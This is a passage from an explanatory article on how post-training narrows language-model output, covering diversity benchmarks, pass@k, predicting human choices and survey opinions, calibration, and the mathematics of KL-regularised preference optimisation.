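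They then ran the continuations through AI detectors, which are programs that estimate whether a machine wrote a text. Pangram, the most accurate detector in their tests, flagged 98.5% of the tuned models' texts and 9.2% of the base models' texts. GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. Machines wrote both sets of texts, so the detectors are mostly responding to something that tuning adds. One weaker detector, Fast-DetectGPT, did not show this pattern, but it also flagged a lot of human writing.

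Some of the gap comes from the prompts. The base models received plain text to continue, while the tuned models received an instruction in their chat format. When Anand and colleagues gave three tuned models the same plain text as their base models, the tuned models' detection rates were still 31 to 90 percentage points higher than the base models' rates. The comparison covers all of post-training, and they do not say whether the style comes from instruction data, preference training, safety policies or formatting habits.

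Their other measure was overlap with existing text. For each word in a continuation, a program finds the longest run of words starting there that also occurs in a huge collection of text from before 2023. If ℓ_i is the length of that run for word i, and the text has N words, the overlap is

(ℓ_1 + ℓ_2 + … + ℓ_N) / N

Human continuations had the highest word overlap in all five genres, followed by base models and then tuned models. Anand and colleagues treat this as evidence that tuning moves a model away from human writing. Low overlap is poor evidence of originality, though. By that standard the tuned texts would be the most original of the three, but a text can avoid phrases that people have used before and still sound like every other text from a chat assistant.

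### Sameness across many answers

Testing variety requires a different method, collecting many answers to the same prompt. Jiang and colleagues gave 25 leading models 100 open-ended requests taken from real chats and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They converted every answer to an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and scored the similarity of each pair, with identical texts scoring 1. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models returned the same motto, word for word, for a self-help page.

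A similarity score of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Jiang and colleagues used pairs of answers to different requests, which score only about 0.11. But any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, whoever writes them. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of those pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. So the models do repeat themselves, but their answers exceed 0.8 about two to three times as often as this stricter baseline, a much smaller difference than the gap between 0.11 and 0.8 suggests.

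In the best-known example from Jiang and colleagues, models were asked for a metaphor about time, and the answers reportedly formed two clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each answer compared time to. In 2,150 answers from the open-weight models in the original study, 90% mentioned a river and only 3% mentioned weaving. The rest used dozens of other images. When Schaeffer and colleagues tried the request on 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 80.5% of the answers mentioned a river. Some of the rarer images came from answers that offered several metaphors. Among answers with a single metaphor, 85% used a river.

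"Time" was one of the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a room full of people might make the same comparison. Neither team has human answers to the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

Jiang and colleagues do not settle what causes the sameness, which could be pretraining data, tuning or synthetic text. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024), a smaller study that includes human data, compares models before and after preference training, using five pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. In one task, each model simulated 150 people, who each named a colour twice for each of 199 words, such as "chalk" or "obligation". In the other, simulated people judged which of two animals or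 politicians was more like a third, and a statistical model estimated whether everyone shared one concept of each.

The colour score measures how much more the answers of two different people differ than two answers from the same person. A score near zero means the supposed population is effectively a single noisy individual. The human average was 15.8, on a scale of perceived colour difference. No model came close to human diversity, and the preference-trained models were generally less diverse than the models they were paired with. In four of the five pairs, the other model had already been trained to follow instructions, so most of the evidence concerns preference optimisation rather than post-training as a whole. Only the Llama 2 pair compared a base model with its chat version.

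### When variety is only noise

Most diversity measures count a failed answer as a different answer. A base model may go off topic, repeat a sentence until it reaches its output limit, or produce something other than what the user wanted. Each failure makes the set of outputs look more varied, so a high diversity score can mean that the model is bad at the task.

There is good evidence that base models fail in these ways. Anand and colleagues had to filter degenerate text out of the base models' continuations before they could test the detectors fairly. In a separate test on 50 openings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the tuned continuation over the base one 94% of the time for fluency and 97% for relevance. Human judges also favoured the tuned continuations in a small check, which matters because a tuned model like Claude might be biased towards its own kind of prose. The human judges saw smaller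 gaps, with a tuned lead of 0.86 points for fluency (against 1.69 from Claude) and 1.00 for relevance (against 2.82).

The poetry contests left out some of these failures too. West and Potts kept generating until they had enough poems of exactly four lines, so the raters never saw longer or shorter attempts. West and Potts also used only the 70B models, because the 8B models were much worse at the task. Even after this filtering, one base-model poem contains the line "To rest in flowery night-beds, to fruit", which could be either a daring choice or a mistake.

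Despite the quality gap, a model may not have to lose its variety of style to become fluent. Anand and colleagues averaged the internal activations of tuned and base models over the same prompts, took the difference, and removed that component from the tuned model as it wrote. For seven of 11 tuned models, Pangram's detection rate fell by 73 to 98 percentage points. Removing random components instead hardly changed it. Claude still judged the altered texts more fluent than the base models' texts 66% of the time and more relevant 95% of the time, but it judged the ordinary tuned texts better than either. Stronger removal made the writing worse, and on Tülu 3 8B, detection fell by only 6 points. Style can therefore be partly separated from competence, more so in some models than in others.

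### Counting only useful differences

A fairer benchmark would count an answer only if it is both new and good. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) does this with 1,100 prompts that ought to have many acceptable answers, such as "Tell me a riddle". Each model answers every prompt ten times. Two answers count as the same if a user who has seen one would gain nothing from the other, as with two stories that differ only in their characters' names. A small classifier makes this decision, but it often disagrees with human labels. The paper gives the rate of agreement as 79% in one place and 71% in another.

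The number of different answers is the distinct score. The utility score also takes quality into account. It imagines a user who reads one answer and asks for another with probability p, which Zhang and colleagues set at 0.8. For k answers the score is

utility = (1 − p) / (1 − p^k) × Σ p^(i−1) · new_i · u_i

Here u_i is the quality of answer i on a scale from 1 to 10, and new_i is 1 if the answer differs from all earlier ones and 0 otherwise. With ten answers, the first has a weight of about 0.224, and each later one has 80% of the weight of the one before. A model that gives an answer of quality 9 and then repeats it nine times scores 0.224 × 9, or about 2.0. Ten different answers score 4.0 if each has quality 4 and 2.0 if each has quality 2, so variety can make up for modest quality but adds little to poor answers.

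The two scores rank models quite differently:

| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Utility, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.24 | 3.76 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

Llama 3.2 1B gave the most varied answers of all 20 models, but so many were poor that its utility is below GPT-4o's. Gemma 2 2B gave slightly fewer different answers and had the highest utility of any model tested. A raw count of different answers is therefore misleading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score is barely above the 2.24 that a model would get by giving one perfect answer ten times. The models date from 2024 and early 2025 and are all tuned, so the table doesn't show how a large base model would score on utility.

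The benchmark's measure of quality also has a problem. The values of u_i come from a reward model, and reward models learn from the kind of preference data that had no relation to originality in the poetry contests, so a strange but excellent poem might get a low score. Utility is a good guide for someone who wants several decent gift ideas, but it may understate what a base model offers a poet.

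Zhang and colleagues also had eight people, all from their own group, answer 100 of the prompts. Most models' independent answers varied less than the people's. When the team showed Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro their earlier answers and asked for a different one each time, all three gave answers about as varied as the people's. The tuned models could evidently produce other answers, but rarely did when each request was made separately.

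For a writer, the case for a base model depends on how many bad drafts they are willing to read and discard. Someone who reads twenty drafts to find one surprising line can accept nineteen failures, but a company that sends the first draft straight to a customer needs that draft to be usable.

### Many attempts at one problem

Variety also helps with problems that have a checkable answer, since a program can generate many attempts and keep one that passes. The standard measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, then

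pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Researchers average this over a set of problems. Suppose a test has two problems. A base model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, the model solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B.

| | Problem A | Problem B | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 2% | 16% | 55% | 93% |
| Trained model | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% | 50% |

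The trained model is nearly three times as good as the base model with a single attempt. The base model is ahead from the seventh attempt onwards, because it still has a small chance of solving B.

Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, reported this pattern for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the training stage in which a program checks the model's answers. They compared base models with their trained versions across several model families, sizes, benchmarks and training algorithms. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them with many. They concluded that the trained models' reasoning paths were all already present in the base models, and that training makes a good path more likely to come up but leaves the model unable to solve some problems that the base model occasionally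 could.

This dispute is about reasoning training, which rewards models for correct answers and not for refusing requests or avoiding harm. Even if Yue and colleagues are right, their result is not evidence that safety tuning makes models worse at solving problems.

A large k also lets a model score well by guessing. If the answer to a maths problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, a program that guesses blindly has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right on each attempt. Its pass@1000 is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. A base model whose answers vary widely gets some of this benefit, so a correct final number doesn't show that it reasoned its way there. Guessing is less of a concern for programming problems with thorough tests, which are very hard to pass by luck.

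*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes in its title the conclusion about what training can achieve, for training that follows a curriculum (a planned order of problems). The order could plausibly matter because common training algorithms compare several attempts at the same problem and learn only when some succeed and others fail. A model therefore learns nothing from a problem it never solves. Practice on easier problems could help it solve harder ones some of the time, and it could then learn from those too. The findings of Yue and colleagues may therefore reflect how this training is usually run rather than a limit on what it can do.

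### Several right answers to one problem

Pass@k doesn't measure whether the correct attempts differ. Many problems have several solutions, and a user may want more than one, for instance to find the cheapest timetable among those that work. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of such problems, including graph colouring, writing Python code and planning under constraints. A program checks whether each answer is correct and identifies which solution it is, so no language model has to judge whether two answers are different solutions.

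Counting the different correct answers would mix up variety with accuracy. Suppose one model is right 20% of the time and spreads its right answers evenly over four solutions. Another is always right but gives the same solution 90% of the time and a second solution 10% of the time. In eight attempts the accurate model finds 1.57 different solutions on average and the other finds only 1.35. d'Aliberti and colleagues therefore use the probability that two correct answers are different solutions:

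1 − Σ q_c²

where q_c is the share of correct answers that use solution c. The less accurate model scores 0.75 on this measure and the accurate one scores 0.18, which fits how they behave when they get the problem right.

d'Aliberti and colleagues applied three versions of reinforcement learning to a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model in five kinds of problem. Variety among correct answers fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. In the Python tasks, the model initially solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way. After one version of the training, the number was as low as 22.

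Large current models vary their answers even less. In a harder set of 128 graph problems, GPT-5.6 Sol coloured every graph correctly in all eight attempts, but those eight attempts produced only 1.16 different colourings per graph on average. More attempts barely helped. In the Python tasks, 512 attempts found fewer than 2% of the known solutions. Across the three easier levels, the leading models answered 99.1% of questions correctly, with an average variety score of 0.23. The most varied model with fewer than 2 billion parameters scored 0.57 but answered only 27% of the questions correctly.

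Better reasoning doesn't seem to require this narrowing. A checker gives every correct solution the same reward, so the model gets the most practice at the solution it already finds most often, and then produces that solution even more often. d'Aliberti and colleagues stored one example of each correct solution the model found during training and had it practise all of them equally often. Models trained this way solved more problems, and in more ways, than models trained without the stored examples.

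## Predicting how people answer and choose

Researchers and companies increasingly use language models as stand-ins for people, for instance to try out a survey or to estimate how customers will react to a price. A good stand-in has to behave as people do, including making the same mistakes.

Psychologists and economists distinguish normative accounts of behaviour, which set out how people should choose, from descriptive accounts, which set out how they do choose. Suppose one player proposes a split of $100, and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. If the offer is $10, someone who cares only about money should accept, but many people refuse because they find it insulting.

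A normative standard can be based on what people approve of or on what is rational in game theory, and the two can differ. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players earns more by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both betray. Most onlookers approve of cooperation, but betrayal is the rational choice in game theory. Because preference optimisation favours what raters approve of, a tuned model might predict the choices people approve of rather than the ones they make.

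### Reading a prediction from token probabilities

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested this idea on 10,050 decisions that people had made in games. For each decision, they gave the model the rules, the person's role and the record of the game so far. The prompt broke off at the point where the decision should appear, so the next token had to be the decision itself. A program then read the probabilities of the allowed decisions and rescaled them to add up to 1. With two options, the predicted chance of acceptance is

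P(accept) / (P(accept) + P(reject))

If a model assigns a probability of 0.54 to "accept", 0.36 to "reject" and 0.10 to everything else, its predicted probability of acceptance is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36), or 0.6. The program never samples a token, so the tuned models' trouble with random sampling does not directly affect this prediction.

Shapira and colleagues scored the predictions by counting each acceptance as 1 and each refusal as 0, then calculating the correlation between these numbers and the predicted probabilities of acceptance. A perfect score is 1. A score near 0 means the predictions are useless, and a negative score means the model tends to predict higher probabilities of acceptance when people refuse than when they accept. Correlation ignores the overall level of the probabilities, so a model can score well even if it overestimates how often people accept.

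### Games with a history

The study compares 120 pairs of open-weight models from 23 families. Each pair has a base model and a tuned model from the same developer, and the model with the higher correlation wins.

| Game | What the person decides | Decisions | Base wins | Tuned wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Whether to accept a share of a sum that may shrink with delay | 1,788 | 75 | 4 |
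| Persuasion | Whether to buy from a seller who may be exaggerating, over 20 rounds | 3,180 | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | Whether to accept a price, refuse it or deal with someone else | 1,182 | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | Which of two moves to make, over 10 rounds | 3,900 | 81 | 13 |

The matrix games were the prisoner's dilemma and the battle of the sexes. In the battle of the sexes, two players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one. Across all four kinds of game, the base models won 213 comparisons and the tuned models won 22.

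That ratio depends partly on which comparisons count. Shapira and colleagues dropped a pair from a game if either model put less than 80% of its probability on valid decisions, or if both models had correlations below 0.3. This removed just over half of the 480 possible comparisons. Excluding pairs in which both models fail is reasonable, but without the filters the base models' lead shrinks to 380 to 100, or 3.8 to 1. The published p-value, below 10⁻⁴⁰, treats the comparisons as independent, even though 32 of the 120 pairs are Qwen models and every pair was tested on the same human decisions.

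The prompt format doesn't explain the base models' lead. In the main comparison, the tuned models got their chat template and the base models got plain text. The base models won 5.0 times as often as the tuned models when both got plain text, and 5.3 times as often when both got the chat template, which the base models had never seen in training. Shapira and colleagues also tried ten wordings of the prompt in bargaining and negotiation, including one that asked the model to predict what a participant had decided. Base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons. They do need the structured ending, though, because with a looser one such as "Answer:", the probability they assigned to valid decisions fell from about 90% to below 10%.

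A win can be large or tiny, so the correlations themselves matter more. These are the results for two of the pairs:

| Game | Llama 3.1 8B base | Llama 3.1 8B tuned | Qwen3 14B base | Qwen3 14B tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 0.45 | −0.03 | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| Persuasion | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Negotiation | 0.35 | −0.02 | 0.23 | −0.01 |
| Repeated matrix games | 0.41 | −0.15 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

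In bargaining and negotiation, the tuned models' probabilities barely predict what people did. In the other games, the gap between base and tuned models varies a lot from pair to pair. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the median gap was 0.36 in bargaining and 0.43 in negotiation but only 0.11 in the matrix games. All three gaps were smaller among models below 3 billion parameters. The base models are not good predictors either, since a correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in people's decisions.

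The people in these games made real decisions, but they were all playing against language models. In bargaining, persuasion and negotiation, the screen gave the opponent a human name such as Alice, and nobody told the players it was a model. In the matrix games, players were told they might face a person or a machine, and GPT-4 chose their opponents' moves. People might bargain differently with an opponent who gets angry or bluffs, and nobody has yet shown that the base models' lead would be as large against such an opponent.

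### Where tuned models predict better

The result reverses when there is no history. Shapira and colleagues tested 71 of the pairs on 2,416 matrix games that people played only once, and tuned models won 57 to 14, or 4.1 to 1. Tuned models also won 62 to 28, or 2.2 to 1, on 1,001 choices between two gambles, such as a 60% chance of $10 (otherwise $2) against an 80% chance of $7 (otherwise $1). Many people had faced each of these choices, so the study correlated the models' predictions with the share of people who chose an option.

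The same pattern appears within the longer games. In the first round, tuned models won 61 to 32 in bargaining, 39 to 33 in negotiation and 30 to 23 in persuasion, though chance could easily explain all but the bargaining result. From the second round on, base models won 82 to 4 in bargaining, 56 to 1 in negotiation and 31 to 8 in persuasion.

Shapira and colleagues call this a normative bias. In a single round, people have no reputation to protect and nothing to retaliate for, so their choices stay fairly close to the game-theoretic equilibrium (a correlation of 0.62). Tuned models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.41 with the equilibrium, compared with 0.28 for base models. Over many rounds, people punish, forgive and bluff, so a model that expects them to behave well will be wrong more often.

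This explanation treats the two normative standards as one. Raters reward cooperation and fairness, but the equilibrium of a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is for both players to betray. If tuning taught models to expect approved behaviour, it should move their predictions for that game away from the equilibrium. Tuning may instead teach models textbook answers, which are common for one-shot games, or make them better at understanding a short question.

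The results for lotteries fit that last possibility. Llama 3.1 8B's correlation with human choices rose from 0.19 before tuning to 0.67 after it. But in all five Qwen pairs with at least 32 billion parameters, the base model's correlation was already above 0.75, and it was 0.02 to 0.09 higher than the tuned model's. Tuning may help little when the base model can already interpret the question.

The one-shot games are harder to interpret. The paper's appendix lists correlations with human choices for each pair, and they are close to zero for both base and tuned models. Correlations this low are hard to reconcile with a clear 4.1 to 1 win, or with tuned models whose predictions follow an equilibrium that predicts people's choices fairly well. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the lotteries and the first round of bargaining are better evidence for the reversal.

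History might also help base models for the simpler reason that models trained to continue text are good at continuing patterns. A person who has refused three offers, for example, may well refuse a fourth. Shapira and colleagues leave open whether base models are better at following the history or at anticipating how players react to each other.

### Evidence from psychology experiments

A much larger collection of human behaviour suggests that base models also do better on tasks without an opponent. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, assembled transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments, with about 26 million responses from 208,021 people. In one experiment, people see strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and press a key to show whether each is an English word. Each transcript covers one person's whole session, so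 here too a model sees what the person has already done.

Their measure is the negative log-likelihood, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the person's actual response. Lower scores are better, and unlike correlation, the measure penalizes overconfidence. Suppose people choose A 70% of the time. A model that gives A a probability of 0.7 scores 0.61 on average, while one that gives it 0.99 scores 1.39, although both rate A as the more likely choice.

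Binz and colleagues found that tuned models did worse than their base models in almost every comparison, across three model families and in every area of psychology they examined. The differences were small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. Researchers usually call even 0.2 a small effect. But the gap has grown with each Qwen generation, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models have kept improving.

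Tuning must change which response a model gives the highest probability, as well as making the model overconfident, because Binz and colleagues report that tuned models guessed people's choices correctly less often. If tuning only sharpened the probabilities, the most likely response would stay the same, and so would the share of correct guesses. The gap was widest in language tasks and in reasoning tasks, where people use shortcuts and make errors that reasoning training discourages.

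Binz and colleagues also tested whether models predict a person's behavior better when told who that person is. They put an interview before the transcript, giving details such as age, nationality, education and any clinical diagnosis. This barely changed the predictions of base or tuned models, even in experiments where children and adults are known to behave differently. Personas did not help to predict individuals, though they may still help to reproduce group averages.

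### Surveys and the spread of opinion

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) is an early and influential study of how well models match public opinion. According to *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang, Diggans and colleagues, 2026), the study found that the models' opinions differed substantially from those of American demographic groups, even when the prompt specified which group to represent.

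Shapira and colleagues cite a later study, by Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions of Public Opinions*, as finding that tuned models were dramatically worse than base models at predicting opinions without special training. The largest comparison, by Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, mostly points the other way. It combines 20 datasets on subjects from political attitudes to moral dilemmas, with participants from more than 130 countries, and tests 45 models. The score is

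S = 100 × (1 − TV(P, Q) / TV(P, U))

where P is the human distribution, Q is the model's prediction, U is an even split and TV is total variation distance. If people divide 80/20 and the model predicts 70/30, its distance is 0.1, against 0.3 for an even split, so it scores 67. In practice Hu and colleagues average the denominator over each dataset, because the formula breaks down when people divide evenly.

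The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and the best base model, OLMo 2 32B, scored 15.9. Above about 10 billion parameters, tuned models beat their base models overall. Qwen2.5 72B, for example, scored 13.3 before tuning and 27.6 after. Yet the Qwen2.5 72B base model had the best score of any model that Binz and colleagues tested.

Much of this conflict probably comes from how the researchers obtained the predictions. Hu and colleagues used a method suited to each kind of model. They read base models' predictions from token probabilities but asked tuned models to state percentages, such as 30% for option A and 70% for option B, because stated percentages were consistently more accurate for tuned models. Jang and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's survey error more than halved when it described the distribution of answers instead of answering as one persona after another. Shapira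 and colleagues used only token probabilities, so their result doesn't rule out that a tuned model could do well if asked what percentage of people would accept a given offer.

The average score also hides a difference between questions on which people agree and questions that divide them. Hu and colleagues measured disagreement with normalised entropy,

−Σ p_i ln p_i / ln n

where p_i is the share of people who chose option i and n is the number of options. It is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the options are equally popular. Across 13 pairs of models, tuning improved the score by up to 40 points on questions with little disagreement. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8. With two options, that is roughly a 75/25 split. On a question that divides people 60/40 (entropy 0.97), a base model would usually be the better choice.

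From a statistical analysis, Hu and colleagues estimate that tuning directly raised scores by 6.5 points, probably by improving instruction-following, but lowered them by 1.7 points by narrowing the models' output. This suggests that tuned models do better overall because they follow the task better, even though their predictions of what people think are overconfident. Reasoning before answering didn't help, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell slightly with it.

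Even the best models did very badly on questionnaires about manipulativeness and conspiracy beliefs, often worse than predicting an even split between answers. Hu and colleagues suspect that tuning suppresses such views. That is plausible, but all five models in this part of the analysis were tuned, so a base model might have failed too. The same models were also worse at predicting the answers of particular groups than those of the whole population, especially for groups defined by religious practice.

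Training a model on human answers often works better than using either the standard base model or the standard safety-tuned one. Suh and colleagues trained models on the distributions of answers in opinion polls and reduced the error by 32% to 46% compared with the best alternatives. Under their measure, Wasserstein distance, confusing "agree" with "strongly agree" is a smaller error than confusing it with "strongly disagree". *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) finds that training on human preferences can make a model's responses less human-like, so the answers people prefer are evidently a poor guide to the answers they would give. It also finds that further training on responses that people wrote removes much of the difference from human responses.

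Centaur is a Llama model trained on psychology experiments. Binz and colleagues found that it predicted people better than its base model even in experiments it hadn't been trained on, by 0.28 standard deviations. It also beat its base model on SimBench, but it scored 8.5, while the ordinary tuned version of Llama scored 16.6. Training on laboratory choices helps a model predict survey answers, but less than general competence does. *BehaviorBench* (2026) reports a similar division among newer models. Leading commercial models were best at predicting individuals, while models trained on behavioural data did well at matching distributions. Developers don't release the base versions of those commercial models, so outside researchers can't compare the two.

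### Steering a model towards another point of view

To simulate people who disagree with its usual answers, a model has to change its answers when the prompt asks for a different outlook. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) studied how training can damage this ability. They used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers, one for each end of a cultural dimension such as individualism versus collectivism. They then trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one end of a dimension. Each model went through 12 separate runs, one for each end of the six dimensions.

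The models soon gave the trained answer to nearly every question when the prompt didn't specify an outlook. Dierking and colleagues call this default collapse. It may be harmless, or even intended, if the model can still switch when asked. To test this, they measured steerability, counting a question only if the model chose the right answer both when told to take one side and when told to take the other. The models did very well before training and steadily worse as training went on, even on questions about work and family, which the training data had left out. Supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO all had this effect.

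A model that fails to switch to a requested outlook may be refusing the instruction or unable to tell which answer fits. When Dierking and colleagues asked the models only to identify the matching answer, the models failed on most of the questions where steering had failed, so refusal explains only a small part of the loss. The team then took Llama 3.1 models whose steerability had fallen almost to zero and briefly trained them to match answers to outlooks. Steerability rose above 90%, and the models largely kept their trained defaults. The similar wording of the two tasks may have helped, but the ability was recoverable.

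Multiple-choice questions may exaggerate the loss. Some models that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it in their own words, although that ability also declined with more training. The training was deliberately one-sided, whereas a commercial model learns from many kinds of data. GPT-4.1 mini was also already a tuned model before the experiment. The experiment therefore shows that narrow training can cause this damage, but not how much of it ordinary tuning has caused. A researcher can check a model by asking it to answer for both sides of a dispute before trusting it to represent either.

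### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives a probability of 0.8 are correct. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), which draws on earlier experiments, base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and instruction tuning and RLHF make calibration worse even when accuracy improves. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) gives a theoretical reason: the loss function used in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning rewards calibrated probabilities, while preference optimisation and reinforcement learning don't guarantee them. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier evidence that reward models give higher scores to confident answers whether or not they are right. But models can be overconfident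 before reinforcement learning too. On maths problems, *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found average gaps of more than 30 percentage points between confidence and accuracy in its starting models, and training with verifiable rewards made the overconfidence worse. Good calibration on factual questions also doesn't guarantee good predictions about people. A model that accurately estimates its own chance of error can still misjudge how many voters support a tax.

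### Matching the model to the prediction

A base model is better than a safety-tuned one for predicting a particular person's next move in a long exchange. The prompt should contain the whole record up to the person's decision, and the user should read the probabilities the model gives each option rather than sample an answer. For example, a company could use this method to predict when customers will walk away from a haggling session, if it has transcripts and can run an open-weight model.

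A large tuned model is a good choice for predicting a whole population's answers to questions on which most people agree, provided the user asks for percentages. It is probably also the safer choice for predicting a single decision with no history, though a strong base model may do equally well on simple gambles. Small models, whether base or tuned, are a poor choice for surveys, since many of them did worse on SimBench than a prediction split evenly across the possible answers.

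Questions that closely divide people are the hardest to predict and often the ones pollsters most want to ask. A base model tends to beat its own tuned version on these questions, but it may not beat a much stronger commercial model. If human answers to similar questions are available, training on them is likely to help more than switching between the two versions.

Researchers should hold back some real answers to test whichever model they pick. Huang and colleagues used nine open-weight models to estimate the probabilities that various travellers would choose each of 300 airports. Among Llama models from 8 to 405 billion parameters, switching to a different size changed the estimates more than changing the description of the traveller did. Upgrading the model can therefore change a simulated population more than a change in the people it is supposed to represent.

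## Why tuning narrows output, and whether safety training is the cause

Most of the comparisons so far found that tuned models' answers varied less than base models' answers, but they don't show which part of post-training is responsible. Giving up safety tuning to get more variety makes sense only if safety tuning is what reduced it. The standard objective for preference optimisation explains part of the loss of variety, because its exact solution is narrow under the usual settings.

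### What preference optimisation aims at

Take a single prompt. The trainers want probabilities π(y) for the possible answers y that maximise the average reward minus the KL penalty:

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

Both sums weight each answer by π(y), so they combine into one:

−β Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / [π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)] )

The terms in square brackets don't add up to 1, but dividing each of them by their total, Z, gives a probability distribution:

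π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective equals β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). Z does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* maximizes the objective. Ideal training therefore multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. DPO has the same solution.

The rewards come from raters. Developers usually fit the reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula that West and Potts used to rank poems, with exp(r) as an answer's strength. If a share p of raters prefer answer A to answer B, then exp(r_A − r_B) = p/(1 − p), and the solution becomes

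π*(A) / π*(B) = π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

Suppose A and B start out equally likely, 60% of raters prefer A, and β is 0.1. The odds in favour of A are 1.5 to 1 among the raters. In the trained model they are 1.5^10 to 1, or about 58 to 1, so it gives A about 98% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives an equivalent formula and puts the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1. The table applies the formula to other majorities, again with A and B equally likely at first.

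| Raters who prefer A | Model gives A, β = 1 | Model gives A, β = 0.1 | Model gives A, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.99% |

At β = 1, the model would match its raters. At β = 0.01, it would almost always give the answer that 51% of raters preferred, though so small a majority could easily be an accident of who did the rating. The base model's initial preference does little to prevent this. If the base model had favoured B by four to one, a 60% majority for A would still bring A to about 94% at β = 0.1.

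The effect is large on matters of opinion. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% of people choose a higher minimum wage and three other options get 20%, 15% and 10%. If all four options start with equal probabilities and β is 0.1, then under a multi-option version of the formula, the trained model would choose a higher minimum wage more than 99.99% of the time. Such a model would be useless for simulating the survey's respondents.

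Sharpening is useful when raters disagree because some of them are mistaken. If 60% of raters pick the correct dose of a medicine and 40% pick a wrong one, the model should not recommend the wrong dose 40% of the time. In the preference dataset that Slocum and colleagues used for their chat experiments, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and much of that is probably random error. The objective does not distinguish errors from differences in taste, so the same setting that reduces errors in factual answers also removes minority tastes.

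These figures describe the end point of ideal training. Real runs stop earlier, and a reward model has to generalise across prompts, so it can't reproduce the raters' exact odds on every pair. The formula is therefore better evidence of which way training pushes a model than of how far.

### Whether to blame the reward or the penalty

Researchers disagree about which part of the tuning objective narrows output. Slocum and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximizing average reward, and treats the penalty as slowing the collapse.

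The two accounts are compatible, because the penalty has two parts:

−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π) + Σ π(y) ln π_ref(y)

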